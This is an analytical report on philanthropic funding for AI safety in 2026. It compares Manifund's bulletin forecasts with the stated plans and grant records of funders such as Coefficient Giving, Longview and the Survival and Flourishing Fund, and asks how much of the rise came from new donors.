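# AI safety donations in 2026: why they were expected to rise, and how much came from new donors

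## What was claimed in July 2026, and how AI safety was funded before

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that aims to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. AI companies and governments fund part of it, but independent research groups and think tanks depend heavily on philanthropy. For years, most of that philanthropy came from a very small number of rich donors.

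Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a public directory of AI safety funding, first appeared in July 2026. Manifund is a nonprofit that runs a funding platform, mostly for AI safety projects. The bulletin was written for people who wanted to receive or make grants, and its compiler admitted to having known little about the funding landscape before starting.

The July edition had a table of what eleven funders gave in 2025 and would probably give in 2026. Many of the figures were best guesses. The compiler took 2025 giving from published grant lists where these existed, and estimated 2026 giving from announcements, a job advert and a LinkedIn post. For example, a running total on the website of Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, stood at $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026. The compiler doubled the difference to cover a full year, which came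 to about $350 million. By November Manifund had cut the estimate to $200 million, citing Longview's hiring materials.

Manifund's staff defend this approach in *Announcing Trace*, a post about their database of grants, arguing that "guesses are more helpful than nothing", and they label the guesses. That seems fair, as long as nobody relies heavily on a single entry. Gaps in coverage are probably the bigger weakness. The November edition has thirteen rows, and one of the additions, the Astralis Foundation, planned to move around $100 million in 2026, as much as the fourth-largest funder in the July table.

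In July, the compiler expected donations in 2026 to be much higher than in 2025. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder, was more than doubling its giving, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, was more than tripling its own. Longview had apparently tripled its giving already, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, was about to start. But the compiler also observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's rising prominence "hasn't yet translated into lots of AI safety dollars" from newly converted people. Manifund keeps revising the page, and the edition of 1 November 2026 no longer includes either remark.

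Anyone can check the forecast about amounts, given time and decent grant records. The remark about converts is much harder to check, because it concerns individual donors and the bulletin lists the organisations that pass on their money.

### From donor to grantee

A donor is the person or body whose money is given, a funder is the organisation that makes or recommends the grant, and a grantee is whoever does the work. In the simplest case a donor gives directly to a research group, but most of the large sums in AI safety pass through a funder first.

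The largest source of funding is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving, a separate organisation, looks for promising work, mostly through its own research rather than applications, and recommends grants, which Good Ventures can decline. According to Coefficient's September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, one of its grantmakers investigates the proposal, and a typical grant then needs active sign-off from just one other person.

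Rich people without their own staff can go to a donor adviser. Longview draws up a giving strategy for a client and recommends grants, but the client makes the decisions. It looks for clients who give at least $1 million a year and also runs private funds for people who give over $100,000. Coefficient does similar work for donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna.

In a pooled fund, donors combine their money and the fund's staff choose the grantees. Astralis runs one with money from more than a dozen donors in several countries. According to Manifund, Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, started another, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, in 2023 to fill urgent funding gaps. The oldest of these funds, the Long-Term Future Fund, dates from 2017 and specialised in small grants to individuals. Its parent,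 EA Funds, closed it in August 2026 and replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund because it expected a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, supplies most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, but part-time recommenders evaluate the applications. Around forty other people each have a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 for faster grants between rounds.

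Manifund uses regranting, which means it gives budgets to individuals with good contacts and lets them make grants on their own judgement. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* traces what followed from one earlier grant. In August 2023 four regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a research group that was just starting. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient had ever made. Two quite different sets of donors therefore funded some of the same people, three years apart.

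Money that passes through an intermediary is easy to count twice. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years. BlueDot now makes its own grants to people who want to move into the field, and the bulletin's table lists both organisations. Manifund warns readers about this overlap but thinks it is too small to make much difference overall.

The timing of donations is also ambiguous, partly because of donor-advised funds. A donor who puts money into one of these charitable accounts gives it up and takes the tax deduction immediately, then recommends grants from the account, sometimes years later. A donation can therefore count for tax purposes in 2026 without any of the money reaching researchers that year.

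### What counts as an AI safety donation

An AI safety donation is a philanthropic gift or grant for research, policy work or training that aims to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. The term excludes company budgets, government grants and election spending, even when their purpose is the same.

The excluded sums are substantial. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA committed computing power that it valued at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund leaves this out of its table. It also leaves out AI Forge, a programme of two US government agencies that funds university research on controlling and interpreting AI systems with awards of about $1.5 million. Election money has grown too, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* three weeks before the US midterms. Foundations cannot legally give to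 political campaigns, so this money does not appear in their records, though the same person may well be funding both a foundation and campaigns.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a pooled fund of over £27 million for alignment research. Its backers include philanthropic funders, such as Schmidt Sciences and Zhang's fund, and companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The amount each contributed isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fund came from donations.

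A commitment is money promised, often over several years, while a disbursement is money paid out. In September 2026 Coefficient described a two-year grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a laboratory that works on keeping AI systems under control. The whole grant counts toward commitments in 2026, but a good part of it counts toward disbursements in later years.

### Funding up to 2024

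Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures, which Tuna and Moskovitz started in 2011, and GiveWell, a charity evaluator. It began funding AI safety in the mid-2010s, when few other foundations had heard of the subject. Only about 12 per cent of its giving over its first several years went to AI safety, some $336 million out of $2.8 billion, but that was far more than any other funder gave.

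Tallinn was the other steady source of funding. He set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019. According to its own chart, the fund distributed $33 million in 2023 and $41 million in 2024, mostly for work on the risk that AI destroys or permanently cripples humanity.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became the third large donor in February 2022, when he launched the FTX Future Fund. Judging by its published grants, the fund gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects by August, including $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit that was building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell. In November FTX went bankrupt and the fund shut down. The bankruptcy process forced some grantees to return money. People who had planned around the fund lost several hundred million dollars a year in expected support for AI safety and related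 causes. Bankman-Fried had set out years earlier to get rich in order to give the money away, and was not won over by AI's fame. This makes him more like today's donors from AI companies than like the converts whom the bulletin failed to find.

ChatGPT came out in the same month that FTX collapsed. Public interest in AI jumped and many more people wanted to work on its risks, but the field had just lost its newest big donor. Several new grantmakers started in 2023. Four of them, not all of which worked on AI, planned to give less than $10 million in total that year, and it was unclear how much of that was additional money. Lightspeed Grants, one of the four, got most of its money from Tallinn.

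At the end of 2024, the field still depended mostly on one couple's foundation, Good Ventures. In December of that year, the writer Benjamin Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* put the foundation's share at more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety. Individual organisations often got 80 per cent of their income from it. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, and the "rationality" community around the website LessWrong. Todd, who had just served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, guessed that organisations in such categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that they had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others did in the round he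 had worked on. The fund allocated over $19 million in that round, against an initial target of $5 million to $15 million, and still left funding gaps.

### The donors who were expected to come

Todd did not think this would last. "As AI Safety becomes more mainstream I expect more donors to enter," he wrote. He acknowledged that he was uncertain, but predicted that others would probably cover the most pressing gaps better within a couple of years, or by about the end of 2026.

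Others had expected this too. In 2023 traders on Manifold, a prediction market, put the chance at 45 per cent that a new donor would be giving at least $50 million a year to work on existential risk or the long-term future by the end of 2024. Longview, which had noticed more interest from wealthy people, guessed very roughly that new interest would bring an extra $20 million to $100 million for AI safety in 2024. In a 2025 conference talk, *How to spend 100x more on safety*, the head of Manifund said the world was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI and hundreds of millions on making it safe. He expected safety's share to rise "as people wake up", and pointed out that safety spending would grow even at a constant ratio because AI spending was growing. He also expected billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI shares to become available for safety soon, which was a separate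 reason from people waking up, though the two were easily confused.

Todd named only one newcomer, the Navigation Fund, which is the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. Todd had heard that it was starting to make larger grants. According to Manifund, the fund at one point announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems not to have materialised so far, and the pledge is no longer on the fund's website.

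Ten months after Todd's post, the field's largest funder was still seeking other donors. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argued that outside donors could do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures did with its own last dollar. Coefficient advises such donors, so it has an interest in attracting them, but it gave specific reasons. Good Ventures turns down some proposals that Coefficient rates highly, and it may be a poor fit for AI policy work by certain conservative groups. Policy groups also benefit from funders who suit their setting, such as visibly European funders for a European group. Many grantees also insist that no single donor supply more than half their income. When a grantee is at that limit, each extra dollar from another donor allows Good Ventures to give about one more.

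Coefficient also conceded that it had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and said it was glad that Zhang's fund had already been paying for some of it. It estimated that philanthropy for climate change was $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about twenty times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies a loose estimate of $450 million to $750 million for AI safety.

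The appeal is only mild evidence that Todd's new donors were late. An organisation has little reason to publish an appeal like this when new donors are already coming forward, but Coefficient was by then advising more than twenty individual donors who gave significant amounts to AI safety, and some of them may have been new.

The mood had changed by the spring of 2026. Brooks (2026) announced a public database of funding opportunities in *We’re building grantmaking.ai*, starting from the premise that the field was about to receive billions and lacked the grantmakers to spend the money well.

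### Three sources of growth

Donations to AI safety could rise in 2026 for three separate reasons, and Todd's prediction concerns only one of them, so a rise alone would not show that he was right.

Donations can rise without new supporters if established donors give more. These are people who already gave substantially before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Moskovitz and Tuna are the clearest example. Coefficient, which relies mainly on their money, more than doubled its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025.

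Shares in AI developers, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, may make people rich enough to give. On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Todd's post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, a reader commented that it had convinced them to sell $200,000 more in OpenAI shares than they otherwise would have, to have more to donate quickly. Another reader asked how, since OpenAI's shares do not trade on any exchange. The answer was a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges every year or two so that holders can cash out. On a far larger scale, Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, though to charity in general, not only AI safety, as KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported in November 2026. Donors like these need a chance to sell their shares, which is why Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding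 wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, tied the next wave of money to stock-market listings.

The remaining possibility is a donor who starts giving because AI's growing prominence persuaded them. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, looks like one. He and his sister Lisa founded a Berlin foundation in 2023 that has since supported AI safety groups such as Apollo Research, and in September 2026 he committed €50 million over three to seven years. This timing is consistent with a recent conversion but is weak evidence of his motive, since he may have worried about AI long before he funded work on it.

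The categories overlap. An engineer who feared advanced AI in 2019, joined Anthropic for that reason and sold shares in 2026 belongs under AI-company wealth, because the worry came before the money. Established donors are also hard to classify. Austin Chen, who founded Manifund and knows the funders well, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that Tallinn and Moskovitz are themselves "pretty leveraged into AI", meaning that their fortunes rise and fall with the industry. If he is right, the AI boom accounts for part of what looks like greater generosity from established donors.

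A new funder's money does not necessarily come from new donors. Lightcone Commons launched in July 2026 and by November expected to grant about $45 million in its first round, nominally making it one of the year's larger new funders. Its launch post listed $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others matched it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. The Long-Term Future Fund was to add around $2 million. All three had been funding AI safety since before ChatGPT. Two anonymous donors promised at least $5 million between them, but it is unclear whether they were new to the field.

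The July bulletin inferred from the age of the big funders that new converts had not yet brought much money. But an old funder can have new donors. Longview is eight years old and could still have clients who first worried about AI last spring. If its giving really tripled in 2026, some of the increase may have come from clients like these.

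## Evidence from funders' stated plans: how much more they meant to give, and why

Most of the evidence that donations would rise in 2026 came from funders describing their own intentions, often while they were trying to hire people. Manifund collected these statements for the July edition of its bulletin and filled the gaps with estimates. By 1 November it had changed seven of its eleven original forecasts and added two funders. Its figures, in millions of dollars, are as follows:

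| Funder | Given in 2025 | Forecast for 2026, July | Forecast for 2026, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | 45 |
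| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 10 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | not listed | 10 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum of the rows | 566 | 1,793 | 1,852 |

The GTR AI Safety Fund is the grant programme of Jan Beckers's foundation in Berlin. Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy. The 2025 and July figures in the Transformative AI Fund's row are for its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund.

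The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, so giving more than triples on these figures. Coefficient accounts for 54 per cent of the 2026 total and 46 per cent of the increase. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for about a fifth of the increase and Longview for about a tenth.

Adding up the rows counts some money twice. For example, Manifund had moved $7.05 million in 2026 by the start of November, of which $2.77 million came through the account of JueYan Zhang's AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. But the rows most likely to repeat other funders' money are small. If every dollar from Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund were also counted in another row, removing the duplicates would lower the 2026 total by $68 million, or about 4 per cent.

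The two missing figures for 2025 matter more, because counting Astralis and the GTR fund as giving nothing that year exaggerates the growth. Beckers's foundation has made grants since 2023, and Astralis was probably active too. Without those two rows, the 2026 total is $1.74 billion, still about three times the 2025 total, and Coefficient's share of the increase rises to half. The effect of Manifund's omissions is uncertain. It leaves out the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and lists $7.08 million in grants for 2025, and Halcyon Futures, which backs new organisations and publishes no annual total.

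### Coefficient's billion

Coefficient Giving is so large that the forecast for the whole field depends mostly on whether it commits as much as it plans to. It committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, and said in September 2026 that it was on track to commit over $1 billion that year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

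Manifund's figure for 2025 is $409 million, while Coefficient's is $351 million, because they count different programmes. Manifund added two of Coefficient's public grant lists, $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from a fund for opportunities across global catastrophic risks, which also include threats such as engineered pandemics. Coefficient's figure is a total for its own AI portfolio and probably includes grants missing from the public lists.

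Coefficient's description of the $351 million does not mention policy work, so it is hard to tell whether the figure includes it. Coefficient's AI governance team moved over $140 million in 2025, according to *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a Coefficient Giving job advert from spring 2026. The technical safety team gave another $157 million. Together that is about $297 million, so if the $351 million includes policy, a plausible $54 million is left for everything else. If it excludes policy, Coefficient's AI giving in 2025 was closer to $490 million.

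The growth rate depends heavily on the baseline. In Coefficient's own figures, commitments roughly doubled in 2025 and would nearly triple in 2026. Manifund's figures imply less than a two-and-a-half-fold increase in 2026, because its 2025 total includes a broader fund that its billion-dollar figure for 2026 may not.

Manifund took that $1 billion figure from Muehlhauser (2026), *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post by the head of Coefficient's AI governance team. Luke Muehlhauser expected roughly $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures, plus more from dozens of other funders that Coefficient advises. In the job advert from the same hiring round, the sum of around $1 billion covered both AI and biosecurity. By September, Coefficient expected its AI commitments alone to pass $1 billion, and it had already committed more than $150 million to biosecurity,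 up from $65 million in 2025.

Coefficient also invests in AI and biosecurity companies, and expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. By default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its policy grantees want to regulate. It isn't clear whether the billion includes any of these investments. They are hard to count as AI safety donations because the money pays for safety work now and the shares pay for malaria nets later.

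*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported in September that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes. About half would go to AI safety, compared with 12 per cent over Coefficient's first several years. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, said in the same interview that Coefficient had already spent more than twice as much as last year. These statements do not quite fit, because Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, and doubling that would have used up the whole $2 billion by September. Berger may have been comparing the same months of each year, or the $2 billion figure may have been out of date.

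Six months earlier, in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger had warned that AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026", though he hoped it would. The letter came out in March, only about two months before Muehlhauser's post. Berger's grantmakers had limited time, which they could spend on larger grants to existing groups or on helping to start new ones. New organisations take far more work per dollar at first but can absorb much more money later. If he had to choose, Berger preferred growth in 2027 and 2028 to a big total in 2026.

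### Why Coefficient sped up

Coefficient attributes its growth partly to its view that transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive sooner than it used to think. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking, who wrote the September post, cited rapid gains in capabilities, AI agents that write software, the revenue growth of AI companies and personal experience of using the models. Berger wrote in his letter that he had started each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow down, and each year it had not. He added in a footnote that extrapolating from recent experience like this is exactly how bubbles form.

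Shorter timelines are a reason to make larger grants now, because grants take time to have an effect. A research group has to hire people before it can produce much, and its results then have to reach the companies or governments that could use them. If transformative AI is only a few years away, a grant in 2029 may come too late to affect it. Coefficient has set up a team under Claire Zabel, a longtime grantmaker there, for projects that would matter most if timelines are short. It still thinks most of its grants would be worth making even if AI took much longer.

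Coefficient's other main reason is that it expects a wave of new philanthropy, mainly from people who own shares in AI companies, although it doesn't know how much will come or when. A group with ten staff can't immediately make good use of a tenfold budget, but if it grows to fifty people first, later donors will have something worth funding. Coefficient therefore argues that "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years". EA Funds reasoned similarly when it launched the Transformative AI Fund. It thought the field was short of organisations that could hire people and run projects.

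Good Ventures also has a reason to spend early if it expects many other donors, even if its own wealth and its view of AI don't change. Once those donors are ready to fund the best projects, the projects that still need money will be weaker, so a dollar Good Ventures has saved will tend to achieve less.

Only the argument from timelines depends on AI's progress. The argument from future donors would apply at any pace of progress, as long as the donors appeared, and Coefficient uses it to explain why it is also giving much more to global health and farm animal welfare. Progress had already increased Coefficient's spending on technical safety research, because experiments on models became more informative as the models improved. In 2025 it made over 200 grants for this research, totaling $157 million, up from $46 million the year before.

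Moskovitz and Tuna, who have funded AI safety for about a decade, planned to give more because their expectations changed about when the danger would arrive and how other rich people would behave. AI-company wealth therefore seems to have raised giving in 2026 before most of its owners had donated anything, because an established donor was preparing for them to start giving. A tally of 2026 donations by donor will count all of this money as coming from established donors.

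Berger's March letter gave both reasons and still warned that giving might not rise much, so they can't fully explain what happened afterwards. Good Ventures was "eager to accelerate" its giving and nearly every Coefficient fund had a larger budget for 2026, so a lack of money doesn't explain the warning. The more likely explanation for what happened after the letter is that Coefficient changed how it makes grants. In the spring, two of its managers led a project to speed up the process. Grantmakers now carry out shorter investigations, need fewer approvals, and encourage strong grantees to ask for more money. Coefficient approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after the first conversation. He will use the money to set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

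The grants are also much bigger. Most of the catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million that Coefficient has ever made are from 2026. One of them is $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. That grant and the ones to Resolution and Redwood Research total about $298 million, nearly a third of the planned $1 billion. By comparison, the average 2025 grant on the Navigating Transformative AI Fund's public list was about $1.7 million.

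Large grants tend to cover several years. Epoch will receive about $23 million a year for three years, and Redwood's two-year grant follows one of $36 million in November 2025. Some of the jump in commitments may therefore reflect grants that cover more years. Some of it also reflects higher costs, because Coefficient has been urging grantees to budget for more computing power and for salaries that can compete with AI companies. A group that uses a bigger grant to double its researchers' pay doesn't add researchers, though it may keep people it would otherwise lose.

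Coefficient says that staff time is now its main limit. Muehlhauser wrote that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that when Coefficient hires one person fewer, the money usually sits in an account for another year. By November, 43 of its staff were on AI-focused grantmaking teams, so a billion dollars would be about $23 million each. The job advert had put the average per grantmaker at more than $10 million a year.

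A commenter who had helped evaluate grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund disputed this account. He named five established groups, including the evaluator METR and the research group Apollo, that he thought could each use another $10 million. The fund's temporary evaluators find and fund groups like these within a month or two. He argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this approach works, and that the fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

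Muehlhauser replied that funding gaps can persist at good organisations for several reasons. Some want money from other funders to avoid depending on Coefficient. Others could spend more, but only on work below Coefficient's bar. Others have only recently found a use for more money and are waiting for a grantmaker to look at them again. He also said that his team would spend most of its new staff time on planning, finding founders and starting organisations, which takes much longer than answering applications.

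The commenter had a point about easy grants, but filling five gaps of $10 million would take only $50 million, a twentieth of the $1 billion Coefficient planned to give for the year. In August, Coefficient committed a third of a billion dollars without anything like a proportional increase in staff, which fits the view that procedure had been holding it back. In September it still described itself as short of staff.

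### The other established funders

Longview Philanthropy's planned figure doubled within a few months. *Head of Development Operations*, a job advert with a January 2026 deadline, expected Longview to exceed $100 million a year in 2026. By the spring, *Business Operations Analyst/Associate* gave a target of about $200 million and said Longview was on track to be the second-largest AI safety grantmaker. In August, an advert for a chief operating officer said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

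All these totals include grants on nuclear weapons policy, where Longview expected to be the largest funder in the world. Longview has not published the split between AI and nuclear grants. It started 2026 with six AI grantmakers and four nuclear ones, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for one of its public funds, but staff numbers are a poor guide to how much money each area receives. The figures for AI safety alone are probably lower than the $60 million for 2025 and the $200 million for 2026.

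Longview explains its growth less fully than Coefficient does. Its January advert describes a shift towards "active grantmaking", in which staff look for gaps and recruit founders to fill them, and says Longview covers projects that other funders can't or won't support adequately. In June, Longview Philanthropy's *US AI Policy Grantmaker* named American AI policy as one of its main priorities and sought up to three people to work on it. The adverts explain what Longview would do with more money, but not why its clients would provide it. Coefficient can be fairly confident that Good Ventures will fund its plan. Longview mostly recommends grants, and its clients decide whether to make them, so its $200 million was partly a forecast of their decisions.

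Longview Philanthropy controls some money directly. Its Frontier AI Fund raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and paid out $11.1 million of it to 18 organisations. Longview has published no comparable figure for its other funds or for the grants its clients make, so outsiders can see only a small part of the money it moves.

The two figures in Macroscopic's row, $30 million and $100 million, may not measure the same thing. The $30 million comes from the EA Forum's topic page *Macroscopic Ventures* and covers grants in 2025. The $100 million is the most Macroscopic plans to spend, and its own pages differ on what that includes. Its grants page says that it plans to give "up to $100m" in its focus areas, while its recruiting post, *Operations Manager Finance and Compliance Macroscopic*, describes up to $100 million in grants and investments together. The focus areas include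 animal welfare and the risks from fanatical ideologies as well as AI. If Macroscopic spent a quarter of the money on investments and animals, its AI safety giving would still have risen sharply, but by less than the table shows.

Macroscopic doesn't explain the increase in its recruiting post, beyond saying that it is growing fast and expects to deploy significantly more in the years ahead. One possible reason is that it invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, the Series A and Series B. If it kept that stake, the value would have grown enormously. So although Macroscopic's founders are established donors who started the organisation in 2019, the extra money may well be AI-company wealth. This is a guess, because Macroscopic has not said how much of its stake it still holds.

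The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes an estimate before each round, and the final amount is usually higher. For 2026 it expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds, and Manifund's July forecast of $30 million was the midpoint of that range. The fund then recommended $63.13 million in its main round, for which it had estimated $14 million to $28 million. Results for three smaller rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, were not yet out.

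Most of the unexpected giving came from the Freedom Track, one of the round's two specialised tracks. The fund estimated that it would distribute $2 million to $4 million, but it distributed $31.22 million. The other specialised track, the Fairness Track, distributed $8.02 million, about double the fund's highest estimate for it. The Main Track distributed $13.49 million, within the $10 million to $20 million that the fund estimated in *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. The fund lists a further $10.40 million outside the three tracks.

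Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder, the first time the fund had run a round for more than one funder. Moskovitz put in $29.03 million and Tallinn $34.10 million. Tallinn was the only funder in 2025, when the round was expected to distribute $34.92 million, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Tallinn's giving through the fund therefore barely changed, and Moskovitz accounts for essentially all of the growth. It is unclear whether Moskovitz's $29 million is also part of Coefficient's billion.

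This row also includes money for causes other than AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis of the websites of the 89 organisations that received recommendations that year, put AI's share at about 86 per cent, which would be around $30 million.

Schmidt Sciences has not stated a total for 2026. It gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025, and the $20 million in both editions of the bulletin is Manifund's estimate. The foundation ran three calls for proposals in 2026, on trustworthy AI, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) and the safety of systems with many agents. By November it had announced no winners, although it had promised decisions on two of the calls by the summer. Google DeepMind announced up to $10 million for the third, but that was the combined sum from five funders. Schmidt Sciences also seems to have funded 21 other projects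 early in the year without publishing the amount.

Schmidt Sciences is mostly interested in scientific uses of AI and in accelerating capabilities, with safety a smaller part of its work. Michael Belinsky, who ran the safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and as of November its website listed no successor. This does not show that Schmidt Sciences will give less than $20 million, but there is no announced budget to support that figure and no public explanation of why its safety giving would double.

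### How well the plans held up

Manifund's total for 2026 rose only slightly between July and November, from $1.79 billion to $1.85 billion, partly because opposing changes happened to offset each other. Longview's forecast fell by $150 million, six others rose by a combined $99 million, and two new rows added $110 million. Without the new rows, the total would have fallen slightly.

Manifund extrapolated the $350 million figure from the running total on Longview's website. Longview never said that it would give that much, so its fall from that figure doesn't mean that it missed a target. Longview's other figures suggest that the running total may have jumped because somebody updated it or changed what it counts. Longview says that it directed about $100 million from 2018 to 2024 and over $70 million in 2025, or roughly $170 million by the end of 2025. If the $266 million that the website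 showed in June was on the same basis, Longview moved about $96 million in the first half of 2026. Doubling that gives $192 million, close to the target of $200 million.

This is only a conjecture, since Longview described the $266 million as money for AI risk, and its other totals include nuclear grants. The replacement figure is also open to doubt, because Longview has taken down the job advert that gave the $200 million target and has not published another target. An archived copy survives, and Longview may have removed the advert simply because it filled the job. Longview did meet the other half of its plan, which was to grow from about 25 staff to more than 35 by the end of the year. By November it listed 37.

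The smaller forecasts were mostly too low. In July, Manifund expected $4 million from BlueDot, based on a LinkedIn post about increasing its grants tenfold. By November, BlueDot had given out $9.15 million in 1,276 grants, nearly all of it in 2026. The forecast for Zhang's fund rose from $10 million to $40 million based on private communications that nobody else can check. Manifund's own grants database lists an estimate of only $25 million for the same fund and year.

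Funders' own estimates have also tended to be low. Coefficient doubted in March that its AI giving would rise dramatically, and Longview's January figure was half its spring figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has the longest record, distributed more than its upper estimate in 2024 and again in 2025, when the estimate was $10 million to $20 million, according to a copy of its announcement on Granted AI. Its round in the second half of 2023 was comfortably within the estimate of $9 million to $21 million, excluding money from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn asked to include. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that Lightspeed accounted for $9.62 million of the $21.29 million total.

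Three cautious funders in a boom do not prove that funders' plans are generally cautious. The Navigation Fund's planned $20 million a year seems never to have arrived, and the FTX Future Fund also fell short of its plans, far more painfully. Both cases show that a plan can fail when the donor's circumstances or interests change, and a good record of meeting earlier estimates gives little protection against that.

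The 2026 figures for Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis may also be exaggerated, because they all appear in recruiting materials, and funders have an interest in telling potential hires that they will move a lot of money. Together these figures make up $1.4 billion, about three quarters of the total. Exaggeration is now less of a concern for Coefficient, because by September it could report commitments as well as intentions. There is less evidence to support the figures for Longview and Macroscopic.

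Still, the forecast that giving in 2026 would far exceed giving in 2025 holds even if funders give much less than expected. If every funder in the table gave only half of what Manifund expects, the total would be about $926 million, over 60 per cent more than in 2025. If Coefficient met its target and every other funder gave the same as in 2025, the total would be about $1.16 billion, twice the 2025 total. Giving would stay near its 2025 level only if Coefficient fell far short of its target and most of the other funders also fell short, and Coefficient's August commitments make that very unlikely.

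The plans give much less detail about whose money is involved. The source is clearest for Coefficient, because Muehlhauser attributed about $1 billion to Good Ventures and mentioned other donors separately. Longview and Astralis together expect to move $300 million, a sixth of the 2026 total, but neither plan identifies the donors.

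## Evidence from grant records: what had been committed by late 2026

A grants database lists decisions that funders have already made, so it can be used to check their plans. An entry usually gives the grantee, amount, date and a brief purpose. It names the funder but rarely the donor, so databases are better evidence of how much money moved than of whose money it was. Even the totals can be wrong. In October 2026, adding up Coefficient's public lists would have misleadingly suggested that its AI giving was shrinking.

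### Why Coefficient's lists show a fall

In mid-October, Manifund counted the entries on the two lists that cover most of Coefficient's AI grants:

| Public list | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating Transformative AI Fund | 189 grants, $324.3 million | 75 grants, $240.6 million |
| Global catastrophic risks opportunities fund | 43 grants, $85.0 million | 13 grants, $46.3 million |
| Both lists | 232 grants, $409.3 million | 88 grants, $286.9 million |

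At that pace the lists would reach about $360 million for 2026, roughly $50 million less than in 2025. Yet Coefficient reported committing $352 million in August alone, more than the total on both lists for the year so far.

The main problem is late publication. Manifund looked for the large grants Coefficient had announced and found three missing: $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute. The Resolution grant had been public since July. Adding the three brings the 2026 total to about $527 million, well above the 2025 total. It is unclear whether the lists include Epoch AI's $68 million. If they don't, the 2026 total is about $595 million.

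Entries also change after they appear. In the two weeks to 1 October 2026, the smaller fund's total for 2025 fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million, apparently because Coefficient had redated some grants or moved them to another category. Over the next two weeks, the main list gained no 2026 grants. A funder that commits $1 billion a year averages about $19 million a week, so the list was clearly not up to date.

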